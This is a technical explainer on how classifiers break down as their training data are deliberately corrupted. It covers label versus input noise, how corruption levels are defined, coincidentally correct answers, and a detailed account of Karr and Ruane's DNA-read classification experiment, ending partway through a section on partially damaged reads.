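# How classifiers break down as their training data are degraded, and how to tell learned answers from coincidental ones

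## What it means to degrade training data and watch a classifier fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes: an email to spam or not spam, a photograph to one of ten kinds of clothing, a fragment of DNA to the virus it came from. The usual way to build one is supervised learning, in which a training procedure, rather than a person, derives the rule for assigning classes. It derives the rule from the training data, which are examples that already carry the right answer, called the label. Bad examples tend to produce a bad rule. To find out how much and how quickly the rule gets worse, researchers deliberately degrade the training data by a known amount, retrain the classifier, and measure what it still gets right.

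Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, define a classifier as a function *C* from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, where *C*(*x*) is the decision for input *x*. They also treat it as a software system with three parts: the classifier itself, the training data, and the data it then classifies. Any of the three may cause a wrong decision. They think people too often neglect the training data, even though a defect there affects the classifier's decisions on every later dataset.

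### Scoring a classifier

A classifier can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so it must be tested on examples it was not trained on. These form a clean validation set, which is correctly labelled and stays unchanged when the training data are degraded. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of validation examples that the classifier assigns to their true class.

A confusion matrix shows which classes the classifier confuses, which accuracy alone does not. It has a row for each true class and a column for each decision. Suppose a classifier sorts thirty validation examples, ten each from classes A, B and C, as follows.

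| True class | Decision A | Decision B | Decision C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

The correct decisions lie on the diagonal and total 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 out of 30, an accuracy of 70%. The errors are uneven, as the classifier mistakes three of the ten Cs for A and only one for B. The bottom row shows how often the classifier gives each answer, right or wrong. Here the totals of 12, 9 and 9 are close to the true totals of 10, 10 and 10. When a classifier breaks down, these totals can change more than the accuracy does.

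### Damage to labels and damage to inputs

A training example has an input and a label, and either can be wrong. *Enabling Smart Data* (2017), a paper on filtering errors out of large datasets, calls wrong labels class noise or label noise, and errors in the input values attribute noise. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" has label noise, while a picture of a cat half covered in static but labelled "cat" has attribute noise. Label noise often comes from hurried or subjective human judgement, or from automatic labelling that replaces costly experts. Attribute noise comes from sources such as faulty sensors and typing errors.

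The corruption level sets how strong the degradation is, and its meaning depends on what is corrupted. With 80% label corruption, the images are unchanged but only one in five keeps its true label. With 80% pixel corruption, each 28 by 28 image keeps only about 157 of its 784 original pixels, and all the labels remain correct.

The second kind of damage can be surprisingly harmless. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on three standard collections of greyscale images, each with ten classes. They gave each training pixel a probability *p* of being replaced by a random value, left the labels alone, and tested on clean images. By *p* = 0.75, a person can barely recognise the training images. At *p* = 0.8, the networks still reached about 70% accuracy or better on all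 three collections, and they fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, only as *p* approached 1. The random pixels differ from image to image and largely cancel out over thousands of examples, so the pattern in each class's average image remains even when the individual images are almost unrecognisable.

Karr and Ruane damaged the same DNA data in both ways. They altered individual bases (the chemical letters of the sequence) in most of their experiments and the labels in others.

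### The basic experiment

The experimenter trains a classifier on the clean training data to get a baseline score, then corrupts the training data at a low level, trains a new classifier on it, and scores that classifier on the clean validation set. The experimenter repeats the corruption, training and scoring at increasingly high levels of corruption, always with the same validation examples, to produce a curve of accuracy against corruption level. A breakdown is a steep fall in accuracy over a narrow range of levels.

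Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, defines the loop formally. A corruption operator turns the clean training set *D*₀ into a corrupted set *D*ₖ. A learning algorithm *A*, started from a random seed *s*ₖ, produces the model *f*ₖ = *A*(*D*ₖ; *s*ₖ). The model's score is *p*ₖ = Perf(*f*ₖ, *D*_test), where the test set *D*_test is never corrupted. Maurino ran this on records of 12,330 visits to an online shop, which the classifier had to sort by whether they ended in a purchase. The study trained 21,840 models, using 14 learning algorithms, corruption levels of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and 30 repetitions of each configuration.

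Maurino kept the same test examples at every level within each repetition and fixed the algorithms' settings throughout, so only the change in training data could change the score. Maurino concedes that the default settings suit some algorithms badly and that part of a poor curve may reflect those settings. Five levels also give a coarse curve. An abrupt fall between 60 and 80% would look like a slope between two points, and a fall beyond 80% would not show up. Not every kind of damage leads to failure. Of 728 combinations of algorithm, error type and corrupted column, only 44 showed a statistically significant change that averaged more than 5% of the baseline score.

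Validation data should be clean, even though real users often have poor data for both training and testing, because otherwise the effect of the training data can't be isolated. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three situations: poor training data with good test data, good training data with poor test data, and poor data in both. All three occur in practice, but only the first isolates the effect of the training data. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted the test images as well as the training images, the networks did best after training on images with about the same amount of corruption, and worse after training on clean ones. On clean test images, the same networks did best after training on clean images. An experimenter who tested only on corrupted images might therefore conclude that corrupting the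 training data improves a classifier on clean images too.

Even datasets treated as clean can contain errors. Budach and colleagues had to make clean versions of several of their datasets by hand before polluting them. They cite an estimate that the test sets in one well-known survey of benchmarks had wrong labels on 3.3% of examples on average. With errors like that in the validation set, even a perfect classifier would score below 100%.

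### Why worsen data on purpose

The people who run these experiments want good data, but they degrade it because quality is hard to raise on demand and easy to lower by a known amount. Karr and Ruane note that improving data is expensive and often statistically dubious, except in a few fields such as official statistics, where methods for correcting and completing survey answers have a firm theoretical basis. Cleaning also makes the effect of data quality harder to measure. Budach and colleagues point out that the results of an earlier study of cleaned data depended partly on how well the cleaning method worked. An experimenter who adds the errors knows how many there are and where, and can keep adding them until only noise is left.

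Deliberate damage can also measure the quality of the data themselves. In *Measuring quality of DNA sequence data via degradation*, Karr, Hauzel and colleagues (2022) called this process degradation and based it on the idea that good data are more fragile than bad data, so the same amount of added error changes a good genome sequence more than one already full of errors. They added eleven outsiders to 26,953 coronavirus genomes: one adenovirus genome and ten coronavirus genomes already put through 2,000 rounds of simulated mutation. They then mutated every genome further and tracked how close each came to pure randomness. The ten previously mutated genomes hardly changed, and the method separated all eleven outsiders from the bulk of the collection.

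That result concerns the sequences, and a classifier trained on them need not decline at the same pace. The first errors change a genome's statistics the most, but a classifier may tolerate them and fail only at higher error rates, as the image networks did.

Artificial errors may not resemble real ones, so Karr and Ruane accept artificial damage only where the mechanism is credible in its field. Changing single DNA bases qualifies, because mutations and sequencing machines do the same. They add that some damage is malicious, for instance when someone tries to poison a genome database. This defence is strongest at low corruption levels, since no working sequencer gets most of its bases wrong. Results at high corruption levels show how classifiers fail, but they are a rather poor guide to what an ordinary user should expect.

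### Coincidentally correct answers

Suppose the training data have become so poor that the classifier in the table above now assigns all thirty examples to A. It still classifies all ten true As correctly, so its accuracy is 10 out of 30, or 33%, and further damage of the same kind will not push it to zero. A default prediction is the class that a broken-down classifier assigns to almost everything. When there is only one, accuracy equals that class's share of the validation set. In Maurino's shopping data, 84.5% of visits ended without a purchase, so a classifier that always predicted "no purchase" would be 84.5% accurate. Maurino used a different score because of that imbalance. If three more classifiers break down in the same way, all four will give identical predictions on all thirty examples, which is better agreement than four good classifiers would reach if each made a few errors of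 its own.

A right answer is *coincidentally correct* if the classifier would have given it without learning how inputs relate to classes. The ten correct As are examples. Acting on one of them does no harm, but they give no reason to trust the classifier's next answer. A single example can't reveal the problem, because a well-trained classifier also labels a true A as A. Detecting coincidental correctness requires examining the whole pattern of decisions or using measures that subtract the score expected from guessing.

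Karr and Ruane use the phrase for classifiers that have become "wrong in the same way". But classifiers that have broken down don't always make the same errors. If one always answers A and another always answers B, each gets ten examples right by coincidence, and the two never agree. Two well-trained classifiers may also both mistake the same C for an A because it looks like one. Shared errors are therefore a reason to suspect that classifiers have broken down, but confirming it takes more evidence.

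In Karr and Ruane's main experiment, four classifiers assign DNA fragments to one of three virus genomes. As the probability of altering each training base rises, the accuracy of all four declines steadily, then drops abruptly when that probability is near 75%. Beyond that point, the classifiers assign almost every fragment to the adenovirus, so they agree closely again and still get the adenovirus fragments right.

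Software testers met this problem decades earlier. *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983) reprints a 1981 paper by Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil on finding errors in a program's branching. They wrote that one limit on any such method "might be termed coincidental correctness", in which a test input takes the wrong branch but produces the same output as the right branch would have. Their method relies on an "oracle", a person or device that can tell whether an output is correct. The oracle judges only the output, not how the program computed it, and a validation set is an oracle in the same sense.

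The problem is common in ordinary software. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, illustrate it with a program that should return the median of three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* but in one line stores *y* where it should store *x*. For the inputs 3, 3 and 5, the faulty line runs but the answer is right because *x* and *y* are equal. For 2, 1 and 3, the program returns 1 instead of 2. They also examined 395 real defects and inserted checks into the code to see when each defect took effect. For every test that failed, they found about 38 in which the defect had put the program into a wrong internal state but the output was still correct. Testers who count only passes will therefore overestimate how reliable a program is.

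Part of the cause is that information is lost on the way to the output. When many possible values lead to few possible results, a wrong value can easily produce the right result. Classifiers are an extreme case. Karr and Ruane's have 5¹⁰¹ possible inputs and three possible outputs, so even a worthless rule can often give the right answer. They also have no faulty line of code where a tester could insert a check, because the training procedure works as designed and the defect is in the data.

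The choice of test inputs does carry over to classifiers. *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, by Hierons, describes a utility bill with a 20% discount on electricity for customers who buy at least a certain amount of water. If the threshold should be 10 units but the program uses 15, a customer who buys exactly 10 units of water and no electricity still gets the correct bill, because there is no electricity charge to discount. The bill would be correct even if the program used 1,000. Hierons recommends using only test inputs for which the right and wrong rules give different outputs, such as a customer who buys 10 units of water and some electricity. Similarly, if a classifier is suspected of answering A to everything, only the Bs and Cs can expose the fault, because it would get the true As right anyway.

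## Choosing what to corrupt and by how much

A corruption level is meaningful only once the experimenter has decided what to damage, which examples to damage, and how each level follows from the last. These decisions can change the level at which the same classifier breaks down, or hide the breakdown altogether.

### What to damage

The experimenter can corrupt the labels or the inputs, skew the class balance, remove examples or add irrelevant ones. Corrupting the labels is the simplest choice because it disrupts the relation the classifier has to learn without changing the inputs, and a single error rate describes the amount of corruption.

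Input damage is often closer to real faults, such as sequencing errors in DNA, but one number rarely describes it. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, damaged 67 tables of data by deleting values, multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, and swapping categories. Their highest level affected 40% of the rows and 20% of the columns, which is 8% of the cells in a ten-column table, so "40% corruption" and "8% corruption" would both be fair descriptions. Many algorithms can't process gaps, so researchers who delete values must also decide how to handle the gaps. Budach and colleagues filled them with a value outside the normal range, such as −1 for an age, and noted that a different filler, such as −1,000, might have changed the results.

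Budach and colleagues also made the broadest comparison of these options, testing 15 algorithms against six kinds of damage. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 19 algorithms. Five of the original 15 were classifiers: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both separate classes using a weighted sum of the inputs; a decision tree, which splits the data on one input at a time; a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples; and a small neural network. The data were 1,000 bank loans, 1,473 survey answers on contraception and 7,032 customers of a telephone company. Budach and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its answers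 for that class that are right. They averaged F1 over the classes, so a default prediction scores badly.

With damaged training data and clean test data, they found the following.

| Damage | Procedure | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Swap the label for a different one | Up to 20% wrong labels cost most classifiers no more than about 10% in F1; losses kept growing beyond that |
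| Wrong input values | Swap categories, add random noise to numbers | Little loss at first for most, then often a steep fall |
| Missing values | Replace values with a filler | Little loss below 40% missing; the SVM collapsed on the telephone data above 50% |
| Inconsistent names | Write one category in several ways, such as "New York" and "NYC" | Little loss |
| Duplicates | Add exact copies of examples | Little loss, except for the tree and the neural network on the 1,000 loans |
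| Class imbalance | Make some classes rarer, with the total constant | Little loss until the imbalance was extreme |

Wrong labels and wrong input values therefore did the most harm. The study's summary lists missing values as equally harmful, but it combines all the situations tested, and missing values did the most damage when classifiers trained on complete data were tested on incomplete data. An experimenter who relied on that summary could delete a third of the training values and see almost no effect.

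The ranking is based on three small datasets, and the details varied among them. On the loan data, the neural network's F1 fell by more than 10% after only a little input noise, while the other classifiers' scores hardly changed. On the telephone data, the two linear classifiers' scores held up until input noise reached a certain level, then fell quickly to the score of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

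Removing examples at random is mainly useful as a control for corruption. Suppose 800 of 1,000 training labels are random. The experimenter can remove those 800 examples and train a second classifier on the 200 that remain. If both classifiers score the same, the loss of good examples explains the whole decline. If the classifier trained on all 1,000 scores worse, the random labels do additional harm.

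Adding irrelevant examples can do less damage than corrupting existing ones, even when the proportion of noise is the same. Replacing 50 of 100 labels with random ones leaves 50 good examples, whereas adding 100 randomly labelled examples to the original 100 leaves all 100 good ones, though both training sets are half noise. An experimenter who adds data should therefore report the number of good examples as well as the percentage of bad ones.

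### Which examples to damage

An experiment can corrupt every example slightly or a few examples heavily. Budach and colleagues did both under one corruption level, adding noise to every number in a column but swapping categories in only a fraction of the rows. They then averaged the two measures of input quality, and acknowledged that the average can't show how much each kind of error contributed. Corrupting one kind of input at a time makes their effects easier to separate.

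Experimenters usually corrupt a random fraction of the labels. They can corrupt an exact number of examples or give each example the same chance of corruption. With the second method, a 20% chance applied to 1,000 examples will usually corrupt between about 175 and 225 of them. That variation matters little when the corruption rate is far from the point where a classifier breaks down, but near that point it can determine whether the classifier fails, so the actual count is worth recording.

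Random label errors can also change the class balance. In a dataset of 100 positive and 900 negative examples, reversing 20% of the labels in each class leaves 80 positives and 180 negatives labelled positive, which raises the positive share from 10% to 26%. A change in the classifier's default prediction could then come from either that shift or the errors themselves. Reversing equal numbers in each direction, such as 20 positives and 20 negatives, keeps the balance constant.

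Errors can also be aimed at one class or one kind of input. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared random with concentrated label noise, using 22 classifiers and 15 two-class datasets of 2,220 to about 4 million rows. For the concentrated noise, they chose a subgroup in each dataset, such as poor people in a survey on high blood pressure, and corrupted 30% of its labels. In their sepsis data, the subgroup made up 19% of the rows, so this corrupted 5.7% of all labels.

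The overall noise rate averaged about 7% across the datasets, but the noise reduced the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by an average of 4.4%. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 50%. On the blood pressure data, concentrated noise also reduced the accuracy of CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, more than the same overall amount of random noise did.

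A plausible reason is that correctly labelled neighbours outnumber scattered errors but not clustered ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because the random errors changed labels in both directions, while the concentrated ones changed them mainly in one, for example from high blood pressure to normal. Repeating the experiment with two-way errors inside the subgroup would separate the effect of clustering from that of direction.

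An experimenter who corrupts selected parts of the data also needs to measure errors separately for the groups that the corruption may affect. When Jackson and colleagues corrupted labels in a dataset on unemployment, accuracy on the whole validation set stayed at about 97%, even though the error rates of different groups moved far apart.

### Two meanings of "50% label noise"

Researchers generate uniform label noise in two ways. Suppose there are *K* classes and the experimenter selects a fraction *r* of the examples for relabelling. One method draws each new label from all *K* classes. Each draw has a 1/*K* chance of returning the true label, so the expected share of wrong labels is *r*(*K* − 1)/*K*. The other method draws only from the *K* − 1 wrong classes, so the share of wrong labels is *r*.

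With ten classes and a stated level of 50%, the first method leaves 50% × 9/10 = 45% of the labels wrong, and the second leaves 50% wrong. The gap is wider with fewer classes.

| Number of classes | 50% level, drawn from all classes | 50% level, drawn from wrong classes | 100% level, drawn from all classes | 100% level, drawn from wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 50% wrong | 100% wrong |
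| 3 | 33.3% wrong | 50% wrong | 66.7% wrong | 100% wrong |
| 4 | 37.5% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 100% wrong |
| 10 | 45% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong | 100% wrong |

The row for four classes also applies to changing DNA bases, since there are four of them.

With two classes, the choice between reversing labels and replacing them at random can determine whether an experiment reaches a breakdown. Jackson and colleagues reversed the labels they selected, so at their 50% level the labels were no better than coin tosses. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model for tabular data, describes replacing up to 50% of the training labels in six two-class datasets with "random ones". If the random labels could match the true ones, only 25% of the labels were wrong at the highest level. The model's performance tended to fall less than that of methods based on decision trees. The two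 studies' curves can be compared only after converting their noise levels to the share of labels that were actually wrong.

The two scales also differ at 100% corruption. Labels drawn from all classes are then unrelated to the inputs, while labels drawn only from the wrong classes are always false and so still carry information about the correct answer. With two classes, the correct answer is always the opposite of the label, and a classifier can show inverted learning. With ten classes, each label rules out only one answer.

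Inputs can have the same problem. When Budach and colleagues corrupted a category, they always replaced it with a different one. Most columns in one of their datasets, on forest cover, have only two possible values, so corruption at the 100% level exactly reversed those columns. A clustering method, which groups examples without using labels, scored almost as well on the reversed data as on the clean data, because the reversal had preserved most of the information.

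### Starting afresh or adding to earlier damage

The experimenter can return to the clean data at each level and choose new examples to corrupt. The levels are then independent, but some of the difference between the results at 20% and 30% comes from corrupting different examples.

A nested design removes that difference. Before the first run, the experimenter gives each training example a random number between 0 and 1 and a replacement label. At the 20% level, examples with numbers below 0.2 receive their replacement labels, and at 30%, those with numbers below 0.3 do. An example corrupted at one level therefore keeps the same replacement label at every higher level. Budach and colleagues did this for input errors by fixing the random seed, so the errors at 20% included those at 10%. Nested curves are smoother, but an unlucky early choice of examples affects every later level, so the experimenter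 needs to repeat the whole sequence with new random numbers.

Repeated rounds of damage can change the same item more than once. Suppose each round gives every DNA base a 10% chance of turning into one of the other three. After one round, 10% of the bases differ from the original. After two, 18.7% differ rather than 20%, because some changes fall on bases that were already altered, and a few of these restore the original. The share reaches about 57% after ten rounds and never passes 75%, however many more follow. This design suits processes that accumulate, such as mutation, but the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much of the data is wrong. Reporting the share of changed bases as well solves this problem.

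### Equal steps do not remove equal information

In their genome study, Karr and colleagues usually ran 2,000 rounds of mutation. Their software, Mason_variator, simulates several kinds of mutation, but in most runs they allowed only changes to single bases. To track the damage, they counted every triplet of successive bases. Some of the 64 (4 × 4 × 4) possible triplets occur far more often than others in a real genome, but mutation gradually evens out their frequencies.

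They measured this with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the frequency of a triplet and the sum runs over all 64. Entropy is zero if a genome contains only one triplet and reaches its maximum, log 64, when all are equally common. The maximum is the same for every genome, so the measure works without an error-free original for comparison.

Entropy rose quickly in the early rounds and then more slowly. To check that the slowdown depended on existing damage, Karr and colleagues put an adenovirus genome through 500 rounds and did the same with copies that had already been through 250, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rounds. The more damage a copy already had, the less the 500 extra rounds changed it.

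A genome whose entropy changes slowly has not necessarily been mutated beforehand. When the researchers grouped their whole collection by the shape of the entropy curves, the undamaged adenovirus genome fell into the same group as the ten previously mutated coronavirus genomes. A genome that changes slowly is close to random by this measure, which may be its natural state.

How much information a round removes also depends on which feature of the data carries it. Karr and colleagues counted repeats, stretches that occur more than once, in the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. The number of repeats 40 bases long fell from 32,530 to 58 in the first 100 rounds and to 2 in the next 100. The number 20 bases long fell from 37,285 to 2,865 and then to 640. Longer repeats vanish sooner because a single changed base spoils a repeat, and longer ones have more bases that can change.

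Short palindromes hardly changed. In DNA, a palindrome is a stretch of bases followed by the same stretch reversed, with A and T swapped and C and G swapped. The genome had 1,128 palindromes with six bases in each half at the start and 1,072 after 2,000 rounds. Each of the last six bases has a one in four chance of matching, so by chance about one position in 4⁶ = 4,096 should start such a palindrome, or about 1,133 in a genome of 4,639,675 bases. Mutation couldn't remove the pattern because it was already no more common than expected by chance. A classifier that relied on long repeats would lose its evidence within a few hundred rounds, but someone who measured the damage by counting short palindromes would see almost none.

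Equal increases in the share of wrong labels also remove unequal amounts of information. If two classes are equally common and labels are flipped at random, each label carries 1 − *H*(*e*) bits of information about the true class, where *e* is the share of wrong labels and *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

| Wrong labels | Information per label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
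| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

The first step of ten percentage points removes nearly half the information, and the last removes only 3%. Accuracy can follow the opposite pattern. Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy up to 40% random noise, but a significant loss at 50%. With enough examples, a classifier can learn from very little information in each, so losing the last 3% may reduce its accuracy most.

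### Which levels to run

Those results also show the danger of a coarse scale. Jackson and colleagues tested random noise at 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Six of those seven levels were at or below 40%, where accuracy changed little, and none were between 40% and 50%, so the curve can't show whether accuracy held up until 49% or began to fall at 41%.

Their finding of no significant loss should also be read with caution. The SVM's average accuracy fell from 83.4% on clean labels to 78.1% at the 30% and 40% levels, while CatBoost's fell only from 85.1% to 83.6%. The statistical test compared accuracies at each level without matching each dataset to its own clean result, so large differences between datasets could hide a moderate decline. Accuracy also understates losses when one class is rare. CatBoost's AUC fell from 84.0% to 78.8% over the same range, more than three times its drop in accuracy.

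A range of severities can also start too low. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) combines 15 kinds of damage with three levels of severity to create examples whose labels are uncertain. The final collection includes only 30 of the 45 combinations because the others created hardly any uncertainty. The same nominal severity can have little effect with one kind of damage and a serious effect with another, so levels chosen for one kind can't simply be reused for another.

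The practical solution is to run the experiment in two stages. The first pass uses coarse steps, such as the ten-percentage-point steps from 0 to 100% that Budach and colleagues used, to find roughly where the score drops. The second pass tests levels perhaps one or two points apart in that range, with more repetitions at each. The scale should include untouched data at one end and, at the other, a level at which the training data provably contain no information about the classes. Any score the classifier achieves at that level comes from something other than learning.

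### What to keep fixed

The number of training examples, like the clean validation set, must stay the same at every level of corruption, unless the experimenter means to vary the amount of data. Papastergios and Gounaris deliberately left out the combination of damaged training data and clean test data. They considered it impractical, since a user would have to clean every new case while neglecting a training set that seldom changes. That is reasonable advice about which data to clean, but it doesn't help measure the effect of bad training data.

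They studied TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads the training examples and test cases together instead of being retrained for each dataset, and found that errors in some rows also changed its internal representation of the undamaged rows. The whole validation set for a model like this therefore has to be clean, and scoring only the clean cases in a mixed set isn't enough.

Most algorithms have settings that someone must choose, such as how strongly to penalise complicated rules. Maurino kept them fixed, but settings that work well on clean data may work badly on noisy data. Retuning them at each noise level shows how well a careful user could do. For FT Transformer, a neural network for tables, Jackson and colleagues found that 30% random noise lowered accuracy by 2.2% on average across all the settings they tried, but by only 0.8% with the best setting.

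Retuning also needs its own set of examples. If the experimenter picks the settings that do best on the validation set, the final score on that set will be too high. If the tuning examples are clean, the classifier benefits from data that a user with only corrupted examples wouldn't have. Tuning on corrupted examples avoids this, but the noise may then lead to the wrong settings.

Random seeds control how the data are split into training and validation sets, which examples are corrupted and how training starts. A fair comparison gives every classifier the same split and the same corrupted examples, then repeats the whole comparison with new seeds. Budach and colleagues used five seeds, and Papastergios and Gounaris used ten. Five may be too few near the point where a classifier breaks down. In Budach and colleagues' study, the scores of the SVM and the neural network under label noise varied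 widely between seeds on two of the three datasets. If three runs reach 80% accuracy and two reach 40%, the average is 64%, which no run achieved. Plotting every run shows this gap, which an average curve would smooth into a gentle slope.

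## A full run: classifying DNA reads with degraded training data

DNA sequencing machines read a genome as many short fragments, called reads, which software then pieces together. When a sample contains DNA from several organisms, as samples from the human gut do, it helps to know which genome each read came from. Karr and Ruane used the task of matching reads to genomes to test how four classifiers respond to bad training data. They ran one main experiment and then a series of variants, which support the main result less consistently than their conclusion suggests.

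### The reads

A simulator produced the reads from three virus genomes, so the true source of each read is certain. The genomes are an adenovirus (Adeno, 34,125 bases), the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 (COVID, 29,926 bases) and the related virus that causes SARS (SARS, 29,751 bases). The training data consist of 1,966 Adeno reads, 1,996 COVID reads and 1,907 SARS reads, 5,869 in all, and each read is 101 bases long. The clean validation set has 2,000 reads from each genome, made with the same simulator.

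"Clean" here means free of deliberate damage. The simulator imitates a common type of sequencing machine, so even clean reads contain a few wrong, missing, extra or unidentified bases. The validation reads come from the same three genomes as the training reads, which cover each part of each genome about six times. The experiment therefore tests whether a classifier recognises new reads from genomes it was trained on, not whether it recognises new strains of the viruses.

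The classifiers work from the frequencies of the 64 possible triplets of successive bases. A read of 101 bases contains only 99 overlapping triplets, fewer than two of each kind on average, so its frequencies are a rough sample of those in the whole genome. The genomes themselves differ clearly. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) measures the differences with the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√*p* − √*q*)²), where *p* and *q* are a triplet's frequencies in the two genomes and the sum runs over all 64 triplets. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no triplets in common. It is 0.234 between Adeno and COVID, 0.161 between COVID and SARS, and 0.125 between Adeno and SARS. Chance variation in a sequence simulated from one of these genomes exceeds about 0.02 only once in a thousand times.

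### The four classifiers

The Bayes classifier calculates how probable a read would be if it came from each genome. It starts with the probability of the read's first two bases, then multiplies by the probability of each later base given the two before it:

*L*(*R* | *G*) = *P*(*r*₁*r*₂ | *G*) × *P*(*r*₃ | *r*₁*r*₂, *G*) × … × *P*(*r*₁₀₁ | *r*₉₉*r*₁₀₀, *G*)

Here *R* is the read, *r*₁ to *r*₁₀₁ are its bases and *G* is the genome. The classifier treats the three genomes as equally likely beforehand, so it picks the one with the largest *L*. Suppose T follows AC 30% of the time in one genome and 20% in another. Each ACT in the read then favours the first genome by 1.5 to 1, and such ratios multiply along the read.

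The second classifier is a decision tree, which Karr and Ruane call a partition model. The usual method for choosing its size gave a tree with 549 end points. They judged this tree to be overfitted and cut it back to 61 end points. The third classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. They used the software's standard settings for it.

The fourth is a very small neural network, also with standard settings. The software's manual, *Package {neuralnet}* (Fritsch, Guenther and Wright, 2019), gives the default as one hidden neuron and a single training run from random starting weights. The hidden neuron combines all 64 frequencies into one number, and the network classifies each read from that number alone. It can only arrange the reads along a line and divide the line into stretches, at most one for each class. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how larger neural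 networks would behave.

Before any degradation, the classifiers correctly identified the following shares of the training reads.

| Classifier | Adeno | COVID | SARS | All reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 80.4% | 87.1% | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| Neural network | 82.7% | 86.4% | 58.8% | 76.2% |
| Decision tree | 75.8% | 82.2% | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| Random forest | 92.3% | 95.0% | 87.9% | 91.8% |

All four did worst on SARS. The network's errors are consistent with it placing the classes along a line, with SARS between Adeno and COVID. It mistook only 40 Adeno reads for COVID and 51 COVID reads for Adeno, but assigned 532 SARS reads to Adeno and 253 to COVID.

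These scores are from the training reads, so they may overstate how well the tree and the forest classify new reads. Karr and colleagues report that the Bayes classifier performs as well on the validation reads as on the training reads.

### Steady decline, then breakdown

In the main experiment, Karr and Ruane changed individual bases but not the labels. The corruption level is the probability of changing each base. According to the source code of the program they used, Debian's *mason_variator.cpp*, the program makes a separate random draw for each base to determine whether it changes, and replaces a changed base with one of the other three with equal probability. It skips bases next to an unidentified one, so the actual share of changed bases can be slightly below the stated level.

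They tested 14 levels: 0, 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. At each level, they made fresh random changes to the original reads.

Accuracy fell linearly as degradation rose to about 75%, at almost the same rate for all four classifiers. Near 75%, it dropped abruptly for all of them and didn't recover at higher levels. Karr and Ruane had expected the decline but not the drop. At 75%, a base in a degraded read is equally likely to be any of the four letters, whatever it was originally.

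The tested levels near the drop are five percentage points apart, so the results place the breakdown only somewhere around 70 to 80%.

From the breakdown onwards, the classifiers assigned almost every read to Adeno. A classifier that always answered Adeno would be 33% accurate, entirely by coincidence. The training data contain 30 more COVID reads than Adeno reads, so the classifiers weren't defaulting to the most common class. Karr and Ruane couldn't explain why they defaulted to Adeno, but note a similar result in the boundary study by Karr and colleagues, where a Bayes classifier trained on undamaged data also assigned almost all random sequences and bacterial DNA to Adeno.

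Agreement among the four classifiers changed differently from accuracy. It was high while they were mostly right, collapsed near 75% corruption, and then rose again because all four labeled nearly every read Adeno. The Bayes classifier and the random forest agreed most often, and the neural network and the decision tree least often. This order changed little with the corruption level.

Even when agreement was high, it was far from complete. In the run of a later experiment with the least damaged training data, where about 95% of the reads were untouched, the network and the forest agreed on 4,809 of the 6,000 validation reads (80%). The tree agreed with both on 3,822 (64%).

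### Repeating the run under other conditions

Karr and Ruane repeated the whole main experiment once, with almost identical results. They ran each variant only once, so a small irregularity in any of them could be due to chance. They also left the Bayes classifier out of the variants because it takes a lot of computation, so the evidence that all four classifiers break down together comes from the main experiment and its repetition.

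When the read length was doubled to 200 bases, the classifiers still broke down at 75% corruption. Agreement between the random forest and the other classifiers fell at low corruption levels and recovered by the time corruption reached about 50%, which hadn't happened with the shorter reads. The researchers couldn't explain this dip but suggested it might be random variation.

They also asked whether a classifier would break down sooner if its training data were already bad. They degraded the reads at a level of 50% in one run and 90% in another, then applied the full range of levels to the result. The classifier still broke down at 75% in both runs. They concluded that breakdown is relative to the starting data, because a classifier learns from its training data as if they were correct.

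The unchanged threshold doesn't require that interpretation. A second round of changes at 75% randomises every base it can reach, so it would erase whatever the first round had left. The run that started at 90% is also puzzling. In the main experiment, training data degraded at 90% led the classifiers to call nearly everything Adeno, so they should have started this run already broken down. Yet Karr and Ruane describe the predictions as very similar to those in the main experiment and don't discuss the difference.

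They suspect that breakdown also occurs in other settings, but they have tested only one scientific problem and write that they have "no evidence-based claim" that it does. They add that it would be "simply silly" to assert that breakdown is inherent in classifiers. They name tests on other kinds of data as the most urgent next step.

### Damaging only some of the reads

In the main experiment, even a moderate corruption level affects every read. For the next variant, Karr and Ruane selected each read for damage with one probability and changed each base in the selected reads with a second probability. They tested all 144 combinations of 12 values for each probability, from 5% to 95%, and reported the agreement among the network, the tree and the forest.

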